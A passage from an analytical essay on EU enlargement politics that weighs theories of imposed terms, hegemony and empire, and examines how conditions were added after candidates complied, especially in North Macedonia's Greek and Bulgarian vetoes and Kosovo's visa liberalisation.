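| Outside shock | 10 | 6 | 8 | War, economic collapse or a hostile third country |

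A sensible government would apply in all four situations, so an application shows only that joining is better than staying out. Forecasts of a country's gains from entry also show only this. To find out whether the EU has left a candidate worse off overall, we would need to know how the candidate would have done if the EU had never existed, which nobody can measure.

*Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber 1999) argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments joined the North American Free Trade Agreement although they intensely disliked it, and that nobody bullied them into it. A later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, applies Gruber's theory to Europe's monetary regime. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a review of Gruber's book on the subject, Rosecrance credited him with new insights into why states join international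 institutions but disagreed with his explanation for the institutions' growth.

Moravcsik and Vachudova argue that Gruber confuses ordinary bargaining, in which the side that gains more concedes more, with the use of threats. They call such threats "essentially unknown in the EU". The criticism seems unfair, since Gruber says explicitly that go-it-alone power needs no threats. They also accept much of his point when they write that countries seek membership partly because of the "potentially catastrophic costs of being left behind".

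### When enlargement fits the pattern

For enlargement to work as Gruber describes, the members must be able to do without the applicant, their integration must have made staying out worse, and joining must leave the applicant worse off than it was before they integrated. The first condition nearly always holds, because most applicants' economies are tiny compared with the EU's. The second is plausible for the Western Balkans. *A Strategic–Relational Approach to European Union Enlargement* (Tzifakis and Vasdoka, 2025) reports that these countries depend on the EU for 67% of their trade and 58% of their stock of foreign investment. Some of that dependence is due to geography, and they would trade heavily with Italy and Germany anyway. But each time a neighbour joins, investors have another reason to prefer countries inside the EU.

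It is much harder to show that joining leaves countries worse off than they were at the start. Poland and Estonia had planned economies and Soviet control before 1989, and few of their citizens would rate that a 10. Their position was probably closer to the third or fourth row of the table, with a gain from entry much larger than 2.

Britain is a better example. In the 1950s it wanted a looser free trade area than the customs union that the six founding members preferred. The Six went ahead anyway, and Britain applied to join them in 1961. It entered in 1973 on budget terms that suited the existing members. According to Moravcsik and Vachudova, Austria, Finland and Sweden also wanted something else at first. They sought better market access with fewer commitments, but ended up joining as full members in 1995. All three were democracies that were already prosperous before they joined, so they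 could have lost from the EU's growth even while gaining from entry. It is uncertain whether they lost overall, because they also benefited from trading with a larger and richer common market.

Whether the terms are imposed also depends on whose payoff one counts. Vachudova (2013), in *EU leverage and national interests in the Balkans*, argues that membership is in the national interest of the Balkan candidates, but that the EU's focus on corruption and independent institutions threatens the wealth and power of entrenched elites more than earlier conditions did. The payoff of a minister who has lived off public contracts might fall from 10 to 3 while that of most citizens rises from 10 to 12. Gruber's theory largely concerns how politicians see their own prospects, so it can explain why a government resents terms that are good for its country.

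### Compliance without conviction

If candidates feel the EU has imposed its terms, they may comply badly. Noutcheva (2009), in *Fake, partial and imposed compliance*, studied this in three Balkan cases. All three concerned statehood, meaning where a country's borders should run or how much power its central government should have. Most of the acquis deals with less emotional matters.

She first asked whether the EU could defend each demand by its own norms or by universal principles, or whether it was mainly pursuing stability. She then looked at how far politicians and the public mobilised against compliance, which she took as the sign that they found the demand illegitimate. Much of her evidence comes from interviews with officials in Brussels and the region.

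In 2002 Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, brokered an agreement that kept Serbia and Montenegro together in a loose State Union. EU officials feared that a split would encourage other secessions. But Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia and Bosnia had all been allowed to leave Yugoslavia, and the EU had no good moral argument for treating Montenegro differently.

The economic case for the State Union was also weak. Montenegro used the euro and relied on services, while Serbia had its own currency and protected its industry. One estimate found that adopting tariffs close to Serbia's would cost the average Montenegrin household €150 a year on textiles alone. In Serbia, a new party, G17 Plus, complained that Montenegro had half the political power with 5% of the economy, and won 11.5% of the vote in December 2003. The two governments made only a token effort to build common institutions,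 which Noutcheva calls fake compliance, and the EU dropped its demand for a common tariff. About 55% of Montenegrin voters chose independence in May 2006, and the State Union ended.

The 1995 peace agreement left Bosnia and Herzegovina with two largely self-governing entities, one of which, Republika Srpska, is mainly Serb. The EU wanted a single customs administration, state-level tax collection and a restructured police force. It had better arguments here, since criminals could escape from one police jurisdiction to another, and the unreformed tax system was losing revenue worth more than 4% of GDP. Bosnia reformed its taxes. But politicians in Republika Srpska saw the police reform as a threat to their entity's existence, and one of them called it "unfair and against the European idea". In late 2007 the parties agreed on a weaker police reform. The EU accepted it and signed an association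 agreement with Bosnia in June 2008. Noutcheva classes this as partial compliance.

**Serbia and Kosovo.** Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, with support from the United States and most EU members. About 90% of its people were ethnic Albanians, who had openly demanded self-determination since 1999, but they had to accept extensive EU supervision for an unspecified time. In Serbia almost the whole political spectrum rejected independence, and the only party that openly supported it had won 6.8% of the vote in 2007. Pro-Western reformers were especially bitter, because they thought a democratic Serbia was being punished for what Slobodan Milošević's regime had done. Noutcheva calls the result imposed compliance. The label is a little odd for Serbia, because other states changed its position without its consent, rather as in Gruber's theory.

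Her later book, *European Foreign Policy and the Challenges of Balkan Accession* (2012), turns these observations into a general model. If people think a demand is legitimate, their government will mostly comply, though high costs may slow it. If they think the demand is illegitimate but the benefits exceed the costs, the government will comply in part. If they think it is illegitimate and the costs exceed the benefits, only steady pressure will work, and the government will just pretend to comply when it senses the pressure weakening.

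The 2009 study's main weakness is its measure of legitimacy. Politicians who mobilise against a demand are already close to refusing it, so we would expect mobilisation and poor compliance to go together. They may also have motives other than doubts about legitimacy. Clingendael's *EU impact in the Western Balkans* (2022) reports that the literature treats state capture, in which leaders run public institutions for private benefit, as the main obstacle to democratic reform in the region. Tanja Börzel, a political scientist, points to weak administrations and ethnic conflict, which reduce the ability and willingness to apply EU law.

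Noutcheva's best evidence against a purely selfish explanation is that reformers resisted too. In Central and Eastern Europe, compliance usually improved once pro-EU parties took power, and researchers found that the perceived legitimacy of the rules made little difference there. In Serbia, however, pro-EU parties fought the EU over Kosovo, and in Montenegro the government most eager for Western reforms wanted to leave the State Union. It may have had its own reasons for wanting a separate state, but Montenegro's later progress toward entry suggests that it wasn't just avoiding reform. The three cases therefore suggest that a demand affecting a country's borders or identity can turn even the EU's supporters there against it, but they offer little evidence about how candidates see rules on matters such as food safety.

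### The EU as a normative hegemon

Imposition works by limiting a country's options, but a dominant power can also get its way by shaping what others consider normal. In 2002 the political scientist Ian Manners called this "normative power" and thought the EU used it to spread peace, democracy and human rights. Noutcheva contrasts this with the view of Helene Sjursen, who worries that a powerful actor can use its norms as cover for its interests. Sjursen would call a policy normative only if the EU also binds itself to universal law.

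Hiski Haukkala, a Finnish scholar, took the criticism further in *The European Union as a Regional Normative Hegemon* (2008). He argued that the EU uses its economic weight and its claim to define what is European to build very unequal relationships, through which it transfers its norms to its neighbours. The prospect of membership makes this acceptable to candidates. The EU has less to justify the inequality when it asks for similar changes without offering membership, as it did in its neighbourhood policy, which Russia refused to join. Thomas Diez's *Normative Power as Hegemony* (2013) draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who explained how a ruling group wins consent by presenting its own interests as everyone's. Diez sees an advantage in the term "hegemony" because it doesn't force a choice between norms and interests, which usually come together.

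The hegemony theory is hard to test because if candidates adopt an EU rule willingly, that looks like successful hegemony, and if they resist, it looks like hegemony under challenge. What they do when the pressure eases is clearer evidence. Serbia and Montenegro dropped their common institutions as soon as they could, so the EU had obtained their cooperation without persuading them that it was right. BiEPAG's *From Norms to Noise* (2025), a paper by a group of Balkan policy researchers, finds that the region has closer institutional ties to the EU than ever but little trust in its normative power. It blames the EU for repeatedly putting stability and deals with ruling elites ahead of democracy and the rule of law.

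Many people in the candidate countries also want the norms for themselves. Tzifakis and Vasdoka report that the EU lost credibility with Serbia's democratic, pro-European forces by being too lenient toward their government. Anyone who calls these groups' belief in fair elections a product of hegemony would need some evidence that they got it from Brussels and would not hold it otherwise.

### The EU as an empire

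Jan Zielonka, in *Europe as Empire* (2006), compared the enlarged EU to a medieval empire, with overlapping authorities, soft borders and influence that fades toward the edges. He saw the eastern enlargement as an imperial exercise in which the centre extended its control over a poorer and less stable periphery, though by mostly peaceful means and with the periphery's consent. The Hungarian sociologist József Böröcz was more hostile, arguing in his introduction to *Empire's New Clothes* (2001) that enlargement continued older colonial patterns through unequal economic exchange, the export of the EU's methods of government and a habit of treating eastern Europeans as inferior.

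EU members vote on how the union is run, unlike the colonies of an empire. Hungary joined in 2004 and later held up Ukraine's accession talks almost alone. Bulgaria, which had to close its reactors to join in 2007, now sets conditions for North Macedonia. Members may also leave, as Britain did in 2020. Zielonka largely allows for members' influence, since he stressed that the periphery gains access to decisions at the centre. Böröcz could fairly reply that a seat in the Council doesn't end economic dependence. But small countries in many places depend on large markets, and that dependence isn't usually called empire.

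The charge fits better before entry, when candidates follow EU rules without a vote, and it fits best in places under international supervision. Paddy Ashdown, Bosnia's international High Representative from 2002 to 2006, could impose laws and dismiss elected officials. He also represented the EU, and he had police reform added to its conditions for Bosnia. Kosovo accepted foreign supervision as a condition of recognition. Montenegro and Albania have no comparable official above their governments, and they can end their accession talks whenever they like.

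### The EU as a model to imitate

Ivan Krastev, a Bulgarian political scientist, and Stephen Holmes, an American law professor, offer a psychological explanation for the resentment. In *The Light That Failed* (2019), they argue that Eastern Europeans set out to copy the West after 1989 because they saw no alternative. People who copy another society's machines can keep their own goals, but those who copy its values have to admit that it is better and let it judge how good the copy is. The EU made that judgement official in annual reports on each candidate's progress. Krastev and Holmes think the humiliation built up and helped nationalists such as Hungary's Viktor Orbán, who told voters they no longer had to imitate anyone.

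This explains why people might grow angrier after they have received the benefits, which theories of bargaining leave out. But countries that imitated in much the same way turned out very differently. Estonia copied Western institutions at least as eagerly as Hungary and never had a government like Orbán's. Polish voters removed their nationalist government in 2023, and Hungarians elected a new government in 2026. There are also simpler explanations, including the financial crisis of 2008 and ruling parties' wish to escape courts and auditors.

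Attitudes toward the EU also differ between two candidates, Serbia and Albania. In a poll from mid-2025 that Tzifakis and Vasdoka cite, only 39% of Serbs would have voted to join the EU. In Albania, 84.7% of respondents to a 2018 survey preferred EU integration to unification with Kosovo. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Serbs and Albanians feel very differently about the EU, though it makes similar demands of both countries. Tzifakis and Vasdoka trace Serbian attitudes to the NATO bombing of 1999, the dispute over Kosovo and pro-government media that praise Russia. A general theory of imitation would need to explain why Albanians, who also have to copy the EU, resent it so much less.

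### What candidates can demand in return

All three theories assume that the EU has the upper hand, but candidates have some power too. Tzifakis and Vasdoka studied what they call "reversed conditionality", in which a candidate's leaders make their help with regional security conditional on EU concessions. They compared two cases that differed as much as possible.

Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, hinted that he might side with Russia but never openly threatened to. His government signed a free trade agreement with the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union in 2019, took part in military exercises with Russia and Belarus, and refused to impose sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. It was also careful to keep good relations with the West. Serbia held more exercises with NATO forces than with Russia's, supported five of six UN resolutions on the war in Ukraine, and reportedly sold ammunition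 that reached Ukraine through other countries.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, was much blunter. From 2015 he warned that Albania and Kosovo might unite if the EU continued to shut them out, and in 2018 he proposed unification by 2025. Kosovo's president, Hashim Thaçi, went further, threatening a union that would also include Albanian-inhabited areas of neighbouring countries. The European Commission called Rama's first remarks an "unacceptable provocation", but later it reacted more mildly or not at all.

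Serbia's vague threat worked better than Albania's explicit one because it was more believable. Russia welcomed closer ties with Serbia, and 78% of Serbs wanted a foreign policy oriented toward both Russia and the West. No great power supported Albania's unification with Kosovo, the main opposition parties in both countries rejected it, and most Albanians and Kosovars cared more about joining the EU. The two leaders' demands were also very different. Vučić wanted the EU to overlook democratic decline during the talks, which did the EU little harm in the short run. Rama wanted quick entry for Albania and Kosovo, though neither was prepared and five EU members didn't recognise Kosovo.

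Serbia kept its accession talks going. The EU opened 22 chapters with it between 2015 and 2022, although the Commission wrote in its annual reports that reform had stalled. In 2021, when the Commission found only "limited progress" on the rule of law, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told Vučić that Serbia's progress was "amazing to see". But neither Serbia nor Albania got the EU to lower its conditions for membership, and Serbia has closed only two chapters.

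It is hard to know how much of this leniency was due to the threat. Tzifakis and Vasdoka also mention the EU was busy with the euro crisis, migration and Brexit, and that members who dislike enlargement were happy to see the process drag on. They say the EU treated Bosnia's failures with similar patience. The war in Ukraine has since increased candidates' bargaining power, according to The Loop's *The EU needs enlargement, but it may not get there*.

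On this evidence, candidates can delay compliance without being punished, but they can't rewrite the entry terms. That counts against the stronger claims that the EU is an empire, since an empire would be unlikely to spend years praising a government that disobeyed it. It also counts against normative hegemony, at least in Serbia, where Vučić defended membership on economic grounds and avoided talking about European values. The bargaining theory from the accession talks fits the evidence better. The EU sets the terms because candidates want accession more than it does, and a candidate that wants membership less, or has another patron, can delay meeting them.

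### What Norway's refusal shows

Norway shows that a European country can refuse EU membership and prosper. Its voters rejected membership again in 1994, and the EU did not punish them. Norway has oil and gas and belongs to NATO, so it did not need the EU for money or protection. North Macedonia is much poorer, and it changed its name partly to keep its path to the EU open. The EU made both countries the same basic offer, but North Macedonia had much less choice about accepting it.

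Norway is still bound by EU rules, however, because its agreement for access to the single market requires it to adopt laws on which it has no vote. Theorists of hegemony can fairly say that the EU governs much of Norway's economy without Norway's participation. Norwegians know this and have kept the arrangement for three decades. This suggests that they prefer it to the available alternatives, though it doesn't show that they would have chosen it in a Europe without the EU.

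The agreement also meant that Norway lost much less by refusing to join. If the members had shut Norway out of their market after the 1994 vote, its position would have been closer to the 6 in Gruber's example, and it would have been more likely to apply again. The EU can't do much about Russia's behaviour or a candidate's poverty, but it decides what to offer countries that decline to join.

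## Conditions added or raised after a candidate has complied

A candidate's government passes unpopular laws now, and membership comes ten or fifteen years later, if it comes at all. Complying makes sense only if the terms stay the same in between. Critics accuse the EU of adding or raising conditions during that wait.

### Four kinds of change

Later conditions are of several kinds, which deserve different judgements. The most common is new EU law passed during the talks. In *EU leverage and national interests in the Balkans*, Vachudova recounts how Slovakia's foreign minister, Miroslav Lajčák, defended this to Serbian officials in 2012. He said the acquis kept changing because the EU itself kept integrating, and that nobody had designed it to thwart candidates. New law breaks no promise, because the EU tells candidates at the outset to expect it, and it binds the members too.

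The EU may also demand stricter proof that a candidate meets an old condition. The rule of law has been a condition since 1993, but a candidate that could once satisfy the EU by passing an anti-corruption law may now have to show convictions over several years. This breaks a promise only if the EU had said what proof would be enough.

A bilateral condition comes from one member's dispute with the candidate. The EU has taken different positions on such disputes over time, as Hillion (2010) documents in *The Creeping Nationalisation of the EU Enlargement Policy*, a report for a Swedish government institute. In 1999 the European Council told candidates to settle their disputes before entry, at the International Court of Justice if necessary. A year later it endorsed letting each country advance on its own merits. The Commission wrote in 2010 that "Bilateral issues should not hold up the accession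 process", but the members had not acted on a similar warning the year before. A candidate therefore can't claim that the members promised to ignore disputes, but it can complain if a member demands that it settle one on that member's terms, which is more than the European Council asked for in 1999.

Finally, the members can withhold a reward without adding a condition. This can be the clearest breach if they had tied the reward to stated conditions and the candidate had met them. A favourable report from the Commission doesn't prove a breach, since the Commission only advises and the members decide.

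### North Macedonia and the Greek veto

North Macedonia has met nearly all of these. It became a candidate in December 2005. *Waiting for Godot*, an analysis from the Warsaw think tank OSW, ranks it as one of the two most advanced countries in the region at that time, along with Croatia, which has since joined the EU.

The Commission first recommended opening talks with Macedonia, as the country then called itself, in October 2009, and repeated the advice in the following years. Greece refused. Oxford Political Review's *The Weaponisation of Vetoes in EU Enlargement process* explains that Greece argued the name implied a claim on its own province of Macedonia and appropriated the heritage of the ancient Greek kingdom. No EU law regulates what a country calls itself, so changing the name was a bilateral condition.

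In a 1995 agreement, Greece had promised not to object if its neighbour joined international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". It objected anyway when Macedonia tried to join NATO in 2008, and Macedonia sued. On 5 December 2011 the International Court of Justice ruled by 15 votes to 1 that Greece had broken the agreement. The Court did not rule on the name, and it declined to order Greece to keep the agreement in future, because it presumes that states act in good faith. The case concerned NATO, but the promise also covered the EU. EU leaders had recommended this court in 1999, and Macedonia won there, but the Greek veto continued for almost seven more years.

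Greece caused only part of the delay. In 2015 the opposition published recordings that pointed to mass illegal wiretapping under the prime minister, Nikola Gruevski, and for two years the Commission made its recommendation conditional on reforms. It was reasonably asking for stricter proof that Macedonia met an existing condition. Vachudova had argued before the scandal that the Greek veto strengthened Macedonia's nationalist parties and made it easier for them to undo political reforms, so the two causes of delay may be connected.

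A new government under Zoran Zaev signed the Prespa agreement with Greece in June 2018 and accepted the name North Macedonia. In a referendum that September, more than 90% of voters approved the agreement, but turnout was only about 37% because many opponents stayed at home. Parliament changed the constitution in January 2019 with the required two-thirds majority.

Nine days after Prespa, the members had set out a path towards opening talks in June 2019. That June they postponed the decision, and in October France refused. Its president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to reform the accession process first, an objection that had little to do with North Macedonia's own conduct. Zaev called an early election. The members then adopted a revised method, which put the rule of law first and made it easier to reverse a candidate's progress, and on 25 March 2020 agreed to open talks.

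### The Bulgarian veto and the 2022 compromise

Bulgaria joined in that decision, but in November 2020 it refused to approve the negotiating framework, without which the talks could not start. According to OSW, Bulgaria argued that North Macedonia had failed to carry out bilateral agreements, especially a 2017 friendship treaty.

In the summer of 2022, France brokered a compromise in which Bulgaria would lift its veto and North Macedonia would add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. A protocol between the two countries added commitments on history, archives and hate speech. The framework for the talks also changed. The Council of the EU's *Accession Negotiations with the Republic of North Macedonia* (2022) contains the draft that members discussed in June 2022, with changes from the November 2020 draft in bold. European Newsroom's *Historic moment* reported that some opposition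 protests in Skopje, the capital, turned violent. North Macedonia's parliament backed the deal on 16 July, and the EU held an opening conference three days later. But negotiating chapters could not be opened until the constitution was amended, which required a two-thirds majority, as Agence Europe's *Long awaited opening of North Macedonia and Albania negotiations* pointed out at the time.

The government never secured enough votes for the amendment. In 2024 it lost power to VMRO-DPMNE, a right-wing party that had campaigned hard against the agreements with both neighbours. The new prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, has not submitted the amendment. In November 2026 the Commission found "no attempts" to adopt it, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Progress Report* (2026). The report also quoted the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, as saying that the "handbrake" on the talks was still on.

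The argument has since spread to a government plan for the rights of all minorities. Republika English's *The importance of the minority rights action plan* (2026) reported Mickoski's position that all 27 members must accept this plan before the amendment process can begin, and that one refuses. In June Mickoski said, unofficially, that 26 had agreed, according to MKD.mk's *Акцискиот план за правата на малцинствата е пречка само за Бугарија* (2026). By 6 December the plan had become a test of trust between the two countries, in the words of Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026).

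| Step | Type of change | Did it break a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Greek veto over the name, 2009–2018 | Bilateral condition | Yes. Greece had agreed in 1995 not to object |
| Reforms after the wiretapping scandal, 2015–2016 | Stricter proof of an old condition | No |
| French refusal, October 2019 | Reward withheld | Largely. The members had named a date, though they had tied it to progress |
| Revised method, 2020 | Stricter proof of an old condition | No. Talks had not begun |
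| Bulgarian veto, November 2020 | Bilateral condition | Arguably. Bulgaria had agreed in March to open talks |
| Constitutional amendment, July 2022 | Bilateral condition, which all the members adopted | Not in itself. North Macedonia's parliament accepted it |
| Dispute over the minority plan, 2026 | Old condition, with one member disputing the proof | Only if Bulgaria wants more than the EU asks of other candidates |

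New EU law hardly matters here, because North Macedonia has not opened any chapters. A lack of readiness does not explain the delay either, since OSW concludes from the Commission's reports that only Montenegro and, to a lesser extent, Serbia are better prepared. Albania was behind North Macedonia, but it has opened all its clusters since EU members separated the two countries' talks in 2024. North Macedonia would still have plenty to do if Bulgaria relented. The Commission found no progress against corruption in its latest report, according to Republika English's *EU report finds progress in various areas* (2026).

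### Bulgaria's reasons

Bulgaria was the first country to recognise Macedonia's independence, in January 1992, and it supported its neighbour's wish to join the EU and NATO. Its quarrel with North Macedonia is about history. Many Bulgarians believe that the region's Slavs considered themselves Bulgarian until communist Yugoslavia taught them otherwise after 1944, and that schools in North Macedonia still teach hostility towards Bulgaria. The two countries also disagree about the years 1941–1944, when Bulgaria, as an ally of Nazi Germany, controlled most of what is now North Macedonia and took part in the destruction of its Jewish population. Bulgaria doesn't want its neighbour's textbooks to describe Bulgaria's control as an occupation.

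The demand for the amendment is easier to defend than the demands about history. The constitution's preamble already names Albanians, Turks, Vlachs, Serbs, Roma and Bosniaks. People have physically attacked members of the Bulgarian minority and vandalised their clubs. (Some clubs bear the names of people whom Macedonians regard as fascists or collaborators, so critics see the clubs as provocations.) Bulgaria can also say that it is only asking North Macedonia to honour the 2022 deal, which the Macedonian parliament voted for, and that the government in Skopje is the one changing the terms. Mickoski now wants guarantees against further demands, and wants Bulgaria to carry out European Court of Human Rights rulings on its Macedonian minority, neither of which the deal required.

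Bulgaria's demands were also known in advance, since its government and parliament adopted them in 2019, before the members agreed to open talks. The main Bulgarian parties say they will ask for nothing beyond the 2022 terms, and in May 2025 parliament unanimously passed a resolution against renegotiation.

North Macedonia replies that the demand is disproportionate and one-sided. About 3,500 people there, or 0.2% of the population, called themselves Bulgarian in the 2021 census. Bulgaria doesn't recognise its own roughly 1,100 Macedonians as a minority, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against it over how it treats them. Bulgaria is therefore using the EU's accession process to get recognition that it refuses to give at home.

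Even if the amendment is reasonable, it needn't be a condition of joining the EU. Two neighbours may have good grounds for wanting things from each other, but normally each has to offer something in return. Bulgaria can offer to stop blocking the talks without giving anything up.

### What the polls show

According to polls that OSW cites, 80% of people in North Macedonia supported joining the EU in 2014, before the country changed its name. Support fell steadily to 60% in 2023, the year after the compromise with Bulgaria, then rose to 71% in 2025. The share who think membership is unimportant rose from 15% in 2014 to 27%.

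OSW blames the decline on the disputes with neighbours, which is partly right. But Greece had already blocked the talks for five years by 2014, and support was still very high, so people seem able to put up with a veto for a long time. The difference in 2019 was that the country had done what was required to lift the veto and still got no talks.

But the dates don't fully fit, because support was already falling before the Prespa agreement, and it rose by 11 points between 2023 and 2025 although the Bulgarian veto hadn't changed. The wiretapping scandal, Brexit, the pandemic and the high inflation of 2022–2023 could all have affected support. Yearly figures for ethnic Macedonians alone, and for a similar country that had the same economic shocks but no identity dispute, would help separate the causes.

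Support probably also fell further in the majority population than national averages suggest. Parties of the Albanian minority, which hold about a quarter of the seats in parliament, support accession unconditionally. If a quarter of respondents were Albanian and 90% of them wanted to join, then 60% support overall would mean only 50% support among everyone else.

Another poll found that 78% of Macedonians view Bulgaria negatively. If it covered much the same population as the poll that found 71% support for EU membership, at least 49% of people dislike Bulgaria but still want to join. That suggests much of the anger is directed at Bulgaria, which imposed the condition, rather than at the EU. Consistent with this, the government has refused the amendment for more than two years but follows the EU's foreign policy completely, including on Russia.

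### Kosovo's wait for visa-free travel

Kosovo is a purer example of a withheld reward. In 2012 the Commission gave it a list of requirements for visa-free travel to the Schengen area, which its neighbours already had. By 2016 two were left: a stronger record against organised crime and corruption, and a border agreement with Montenegro. The opposition, which claimed that the agreement gave away about 8,000 hectares, set off tear gas in parliament to stop the vote. Parliament ratified the agreement in March 2018. On 18 July 2018 the Commission confirmed that Kosovo had met every requirement, and the European Parliament soon voted in favour of visa-free travel.

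For years afterward, governments including those of France and the Netherlands held back, citing migration and crime. They added no formal requirement that Kosovo could have met, so its government had nothing to work on. The member states agreed in late 2022, and visa-free travel began on 1 January 2024, almost five and a half years after the Commission's finding.

Kosovo could reasonably feel cheated, because the members had let a detailed list give the impression that meeting it would be enough, though they had not promised to follow the Commission's advice. Majority voting, a popular remedy, would have helped North Macedonia against Bulgaria, but it can't help a country that too many members are reluctant to reward. The Council decides on visa exemptions by qualified majority, so no single government could have blocked Kosovo.

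### How the conditions multiplied after 2004

For the first enlargements, the Commission gave two opinions on each application and the candidate prepared on its own. In the 1990s, the EU began to publish yearly progress reports and lists of priorities for each candidate. In 2006, two years after ten countries had joined and just before Bulgaria and Romania did, the Commission proposed benchmarks, which it described as "a new tool introduced as a result of lessons learnt from the fifth enlargement".

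Hillion argues that benchmarks shifted power from the Commission to the member governments. The Commission drafts each benchmark, but every member must approve both the benchmark and the finding that a candidate has met it. The number of chapters grew from 30 to 35, which added occasions for a veto. When Hillion wrote, the EU didn't publish the benchmarks or its assessments, so outsiders couldn't check whether a member's objection was honest.

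Slovenia soon used the new system in its border dispute with Croatia. It refused to approve the Commission's benchmarks on the judiciary and fundamental rights, which had nothing to do with the border. Croatia's negotiator said that benchmarks made the process less secure for candidates. Some governments also held up the reports on Turkey's benchmarks without saying what would satisfy them.

Member governments also took more control before and after the talks. Under the Treaty, the Council decides on an application after hearing the Commission, but the Council began to decide first whether to ask the Commission at all. In 2009 Albania's application waited for months while the German government consulted its parliament. The Council held back Serbia's application until the International Court of Justice had given its opinion on Kosovo's independence and Serbia had responded. For the stage after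 the talks, France changed its constitution in 2008 to require a referendum on new accession treaties unless three-fifths of each house of parliament agrees to skip it. The change exempted Croatia but covered Turkey and all later candidates.

Vachudova describes the same growth more favourably in *EU leverage and national interests in the Balkans*, treating the new stages as extra chances to press for reform. The stages are an association agreement, its entry into force, visa talks, candidate status, a date for negotiations, and then each negotiating chapter. The countries that joined in 2004 passed through only some of these. The EU had learned that it has little influence over a country once it joins, so it needed to apply pressure earlier and for longer.

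Croatia's experience gives some support to this view. Ivo Sanader's government strengthened the country's anti-corruption institutions to join the EU. Those institutions then investigated Sanader, and in 2012 a court sentenced the former prime minister to ten years in prison. The constitutional court later overturned that verdict, but other convictions followed. It is hard to imagine this happening if the EU had accepted new laws without enforcement. Vachudova also notes that scholars used to criticise the EU for dictating to candidates and now mostly criticise it for being too vague and too lenient.

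Both authors find that the EU has been inconsistent. For example, it presented Bosnia's police reform as part of the acquis when it was a special requirement for Bosnia. This gave Bosnians a reason to doubt the EU the next time it said a rule applied to everyone.

### The EU's reply

Defenders of the stricter system say the EU was correcting mistakes. It admitted Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 despite well-known corruption and weak courts, and special monitoring after entry did too little to fix these problems. Oxford Political Review traces the members' later caution to this experience. The EU's error with Romania seems a poor reason to require it to make the same error with Montenegro.

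Later candidates must give stricter proof of reform than earlier ones did, but they can see the benchmarks before they start on a chapter, and the reforms mostly help their own citizens. That is a good answer to complaints about stricter proof, but it is weaker when the EU raises its standards after a candidate has already met the old ones. Anyone raising standards carefully would give notice and apply the stricter test only to steps that a candidate has not yet completed.

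The same reply can't justify most bilateral conditions. Revising Romania's history textbooks would not have improved anything that went wrong there. Cyprus is a closer precedent, because the EU admitted it in 2004 while the island was still divided. Vachudova reports that the division then troubled the region for a decade, and that EU leaders concluded that disputes over territory and identity should be settled first. North Macedonia would gain a veto on joining and might use it against Bulgaria. So there is a case for making neighbours settle their disputes before one of them joins, but it doesn't show that the candidate should make all the concessions.

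Slovenia and Croatia handled their border dispute more even-handedly. In 2009 they agreed to send it to arbitration, Slovenian voters approved this in 2010, and Croatia's accession talks resumed. But in 2015 leaked recordings revealed improper contacts between Slovenia's side and one of the arbitrators. Croatia, by then a member, pulled out and has never accepted the 2017 ruling. Bulgarians could reasonably conclude that a member that gives up its veto before getting what it wants may never get it.

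### Why Skopje expects another demand

North Macedonia's fear of further demands comes partly from experience. After satisfying Greece, it met a French refusal and a Bulgarian veto. The text of the 2022 deal also supports this fear. *Why constitutional change alone leaves bilateral conditionality intact*, written by an associate professor in Skopje and published by European Western Balkans, points to two paragraphs of the negotiating framework. One makes measures under the 2017 friendship treaty a factor in determining progress, and the other has the Commission report on those measures at every accession conference, which gives Bulgaria an opportunity to object each time.

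One of those measures concerns a joint commission of historians, which the protocol encourages to finish its work before North Macedonia joins. The commission has met 38 times and made little progress beyond the early Middle Ages. No neutral body decides whether it has done enough, so Bulgaria could hold up the talks over its lack of progress without technically making a new demand.

The census could cause another dispute. Since 2007, Bulgaria has issued more than 216,000 passports to citizens of North Macedonia, equal to nearly 12% of the population, and applicants must show Bulgarian origin. Most applicants probably wanted the right to work in the EU. But once the constitution names Bulgarians, Bulgaria could argue that the minority is dozens of times larger than the census shows, and that North Macedonia's government discriminates against it.

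Even a small risk at each stage adds up. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a new Bulgarian demand at each of the 49 points where one member can stop the talks. The chance of getting through without one is then 0.98^49, or about 37%. The real risks aren't independent, since a Bulgarian government that wanted peace would probably let many steps pass in a row, so the true figure could be much higher. It could also be lower, because a veto is most powerful at the end, when the candidate has the most to lose.

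The amendment would be almost impossible to undo, because reversing it would need the votes of two-thirds of parliament and a majority of the members who represent minorities. The country would be making a nearly permanent change in exchange for progress that another government could stop at any time.

This argument is also convenient for Mickoski, whose party won power by attacking the deal. A leader who didn't want to pass the amendment could ask for a guarantee that nobody can give, then blame Bulgaria when it didn't come. OSW nevertheless thinks the fear is justified, noting that in 2025 Bulgarian members of the European Parliament, including some from the governing coalition, got references to the Macedonian language and identity removed from a report on North Macedonia's progress.

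### What guarantee would answer the fear

Skopje wants the EU to guarantee that the amendment is the last condition before the talks open. The Council of the EU (2022) came close to this in July 2022, when it declared itself ready to hold the next conference "without further delays nor additional political decision" once North Macedonia had changed its constitution. The declaration covers only the conference that completes the opening phase, and Bulgaria would keep its veto over the many decisions on clusters and chapters that follow.

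Prime Minister Mickoski has suggested changing the order instead. According to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026), he would amend the constitution but not apply the change until every EU member had ratified North Macedonia's accession. Bulgaria would get nothing until it had given up its last veto, which would protect North Macedonia but leave Bulgaria with the whole risk of a broken promise. Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, insisted in June 2026 that the amendment come before the talks.

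The Skopje academic proposes to divide the risk. The amendment would take effect at once, as the EU requires. If the Commission then found that North Macedonia had met its benchmarks, but the Council blocked it without naming any failure to meet EU law, the amendment would be suspended until the block ended. The suspension clause would expire on the day North Macedonia joined. This ties the concession to the reward, much as the EU ties a candidate's progress to its reforms. But the academic also says that Bulgarians' rights in North Macedonia don't depend on the preamble, so suspending the amendment would take away only a symbol. That would deter Bulgaria only if it values the symbol enough, and its six years of blocking North Macedonia suggest that it values it a lot.

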